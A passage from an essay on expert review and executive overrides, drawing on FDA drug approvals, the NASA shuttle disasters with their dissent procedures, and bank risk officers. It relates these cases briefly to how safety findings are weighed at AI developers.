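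Woodcock argued in writing that the research linking dystrophin to muscle strength was too unreliable to support a minimum useful level of the protein, and that small increases probably mattered. She also thought reviewers worried too much about approving a useless drug and too little about rejecting a useful one, which harms patients. She told the FDA's dispute board in an interview that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", or it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Sarepta's finances were a generalist's consideration that nobody had asked the reviewers to weigh.

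Ellis Unger, head of the office responsible for the review, appealed. The dispute board could examine only whether the process was fair, and it concluded that Unger had been able to make his case. But it criticised Woodcock for announcing her intention before she had seen even a draft of the reviews, and feared that this had discouraged debate. One reviewer who knew the dystrophin research very well offered no comments on Woodcock's draft decision, believing that she had already made up her mind. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this loss of effort. At least two members of the team had left the FDA or were leaving after the dispute and the outside pressure surrounding it.

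Borio thought the data were inadequate, and the board urged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science or appoint experts to do so. Califf deferred to Woodcock. He later said he "didn't think a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions" (BioCentury, *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision*, 2016). That restraint protects science from politics, but here it also meant that only Woodcock, whose decision Unger was disputing, ruled on his scientific objection.

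Ten years later, nobody can say whether Woodcock was right. The FDA required Sarepta only to test whether higher doses worked better, not whether eteplirsen slowed the disease, according to BioPharma Dive (2025). Two related drugs, which the FDA approved on the same kind of evidence, missed the main goal of their own trial in 2025. That counts somewhat against Woodcock's reasoning, though Sarepta (2026) announced that the FDA has agreed to consider both drugs for full approval. Woodcock had defended early approval partly on the grounds that companies must do confirmatory studies afterwards, but an override that relies on future evidence needs a study that could prove it wrong.

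### Aducanumab

Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2019, when an early analysis suggested that both would fail. Fuller data then showed slightly slower decline at a high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other. In November 2020, 10 of the FDA's 11 advisers voted that the better trial was not good enough evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency's statisticians were also unconvinced, but its neurology office favoured approval.

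In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it removed amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain that many researchers blame for the disease. Patrizia Cavazzoni, a psychiatrist who then ran the drug centre, backed the decision. But FDA officials had told the advisers at the meeting that the agency was not using plaque removal as grounds for approval, so the advisers never voted on whether it justified approval.

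Three of them resigned. One, Aaron Kesselheim, said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022). (Kesselheim also co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.)

Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024, citing business priorities, and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Two other drugs that clear plaque have since modestly slowed decline in large trials, which gives the FDA's argument some support but doesn't show that aducanumab worked. The main procedural fault was that officials didn't show the new argument to their advisers before acting on it. A requirement for written reasons would not have fixed this, because the FDA did publish its reasons.

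### Elevidys

Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin. Peter Marks, a blood cancer specialist who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled his staff on it twice. After the second time, KFF Health News' *Despite Staff Opposition, FDA Official OKs Sarepta’s Duchenne Gene Therapy* counted three decisions in which FDA officials had overruled staff in Sarepta's favour, including the one on eteplirsen.

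In 2023 the clinical, pharmacology and statistical reviewers all declined to recommend approving Elevidys, but the advisory committee voted 8 to 6 for approval. A randomised trial of 41 boys had shown no clear benefit overall. Marks's *Center Director Decisional Memo* relied on the four- and five-year-olds, who gained 4.3 points on a 34-point movement scale with treatment and 1.9 with a placebo. Nobody had planned to test that age group separately, and data linking the new protein to better movement came from only eight treated boys. But Marks had a biological reason to focus on younger boys, because those with Duchenne typically start to decline at about six. He approved Elevidys only for four- and five-year-olds.

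A larger trial, of 125 boys, then tested his reasoning. The advantage for four- and five-year-olds shrank from 2.4 points to 1.3, small enough that chance could plausibly explain it. Across all ages the advantage was 0.65 points, and the trial missed its main goal.

Marks nevertheless extended the approval in June 2024 to nearly all patients aged four and over. In a second memo, he admitted the failure but pointed to other results. Treated boys improved more than boys on placebo, by 0.64 seconds in getting up from the floor and 0.42 seconds in covering ten metres. Four of the five secondary measures of movement favoured the treatment by more than chance would usually produce. These measures are not independent, since a boy who gets up faster will probably walk faster too, but together they are better evidence than a single favourable result.

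Because Marks wrote all this down, outsiders can check it. For instance, he gave the gain in the speed of rising as 0.4 per second, which is outside his own likely range of 0.02 to 0.07. He presumably meant 0.04, which still exceeds the 0.023 he cited as the smallest gain that matters to patients. Readers can also compare his two memos. In 2023 he worried that Elevidys might leave older boys with antibodies that ruled out a better gene therapy later, and in 2024 he answered that no better one was available yet.

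His evidence was thinnest for patients who could no longer walk. He had results on arm function from six of them, compared with records of untreated patients, and acknowledged that safety data were limited. In 2025 two teenagers from this group died of acute liver failure after treatment. Sarepta suspended shipments that July at the FDA's request and soon resumed them for patients who could walk. In November the FDA withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk and added its most serious warning. Sarepta (2026) is testing whether a drug that suppresses the immune system can protect these patients' livers.

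The reviewers had objected that Elevidys might not work, and Marks agreed with their assessment of its safety, so the deaths don't show that they foresaw the danger. But patients should accept a serious risk only for a likely benefit, so doubts about whether a treatment works are also doubts about whether it is safe enough. Public Citizen's *Failed Trials, Yet Full Approval of a DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) called both approvals ill-advised. The FDA now in effect agrees about patients who can no longer walk, but it is still unclear whether approval was a mistake for younger boys.

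### Approvals that turned out better

In 2019 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 8 to 5 to delay selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had finished. The agency approved it that July without waiting (*FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided*, MedCity News, 2019). In the larger trial, patients who took selinexor with two other drugs went about 14 months before their cancer worsened, compared with nine and a half months for those who took only the other two. This result fairly clearly supports the FDA's decision to go against the advice, although the trial tested a combination in patients who had received less prior treatment.

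Olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, is harder to judge. The FDA approved it in 2014 after advisers had voted to wait for the results of a trial. That trial later went very well, but the FDA had approved olaparib for a different group of patients from the one the advisers considered. The manufacturer withdrew the approved use in 2022, after another trial suggested that some of those patients might live longer on chemotherapy.

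### When the person overruling is also a scientist

Woodcock was a physician with thirty years at the FDA, and Marks had a medical degree and a doctorate. They count as generalists because they headed large organisations, but they had studied the data and could argue about it in detail. The usual complaint that leaders overrule what they don't understand therefore doesn't fit them well.

Their expertise was also a problem because it let them replace the reviewers' scientific conclusions with their own, as Woodcock did. An executive without medical training could hardly have claimed that a 0.3% rise in dystrophin would help a child's muscles, and could only have said that the drug was worth the risk. If a rule had let leaders accept a risk but not alter a finding, Woodcock would have had to write that her staff thought a benefit unlikely and that she was approving the drug because these boys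 had no alternative.

But the law didn't allow her to approve it on that ground. Accelerated approval requires a finding that benefit is reasonably likely, so an official who wants to approve a drug out of mercy has to dispute the science. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic when a finding about a model's abilities would automatically have forced the company to stop. Technically trained executives at AI developers, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, are in Woodcock's position. They may well be right more often than a lay executive, but they are also better able to present a choice about risk as a finding of fact.

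### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

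NASA's booster managers attacked the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

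Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers, but nobody told the NASA officials with the final say on the launch that the engineers had objected, so those officials were not knowingly overruling anyone. The presidential commission that investigated the accident treated the failure to inform them as a serious flaw in how NASA made decisions.

The engineers had also presented their evidence badly. They mainly discussed the flights with ring damage, and one of those had launched in warm weather, so the link with cold looked weak. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that damage had occurred on all four flights with ring temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. A reviewer who had asked for the full record that evening might have changed the managers' minds without needing a veto.

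### Columbia and formal dissent

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for photographs of the shuttle in orbit to check for damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return, and another seven people died. This was not strictly an override, because the engineers had asked for information and had not yet objected. But the managers' decision kept them from gathering the evidence they would have needed to object.

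The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an abnormal event and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually gave this role to engineering, safety and medical authorities who report separately from programme managers.

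Under NASA's current rules, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. A formal dissent goes through these steps:

1. The two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations.
2. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an emergency they can present it orally and write it up afterwards.
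3. Management decides in writing. The decision goes to the dissenter and the notified managers, and into the project's records.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal upwards, as far as NASA's Administrator.

The second step addresses what went wrong with Challenger, because a manager can no longer settle a dispute without a more senior manager hearing of it. The check is stronger when people are at risk. The technical authorities must agree that the remaining risk is acceptable, those who will bear it must consent, and the programme manager must formally accept it.

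The shuttle's later safety record can't show whether these reforms worked. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but it had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. At that rate, there was about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights even without the reforms.

### A safe flight after an override

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. They recorded their "no-go" in the flight documents. Michael Griffin, NASA's Administrator and an aerospace engineer, overruled them and publicly explained why. If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until they were rescued, so he thought he was risking the vehicle and not their lives. He also feared that a delay would force NASA to rush later flights before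 the shuttle's retirement. The two objectors did not appeal, largely because they accepted his argument about the crew's safety. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

Of the overrides in this section that ended well, Griffin's is the best documented, but one safe landing is weak evidence that he judged the risk correctly. Suppose the objectors had put the chance of losing Discovery at 1 in 100 and Griffin at 1 in 400 (both figures are invented). A safe flight would have been 99% likely by their estimate and 99.75% likely by his, so the landing should barely change anyone's view of whose estimate was better.

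Griffin's reasons are better evidence of whether he was right. He did not change the engineers' findings, identified a fallback that limited the harm, and named a danger of waiting that the engineers had not been responsible for weighing. Thiokol's managers had no fallback for Challenger's crew. An AI developer has a similar fallback only if it can still withdraw the model.

### Risk officers in banks

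Banks employ risk managers to challenge traders and lenders who want to take on more risk. Before its collapse in 2008, Lehman Brothers repeatedly exceeded or raised its own risk limits, and in 2007 it moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to another job. The financial crisis hit many banks at once, so researchers could compare banks rather than rely on single cases.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at just over 70 large US bank holding companies. It included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, smaller losses on their shares' worst days, and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a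 higher score in one year was associated with lower extreme risk in the next.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that US banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

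However, caution may lead a bank both to respect its risk officer and to avoid dangerous loans. In an invented example of 100 banks, 40 have cautious owners and lose 20% of their value in a crisis, while the other 60 lose 40%. If 30 of the cautious banks and 10 of the others have a risk officer who reports to the board, banks with that arrangement lose 25% on average and the rest lose about 37%, even though the arrangement has no effect on losses.

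Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by following the same banks over time, which helps rule out permanent differences between banks as the explanation. It can't rule out the possibility that a new chief executive strengthened risk management and cut back on risky loans in the same year. Neither study measured how often leaders overruled their risk officers or whether the officers could block a loan. The results therefore offer some support for giving a reviewer high status and direct access to the board, but they don't show whether adding a veto would have made the banks safer.
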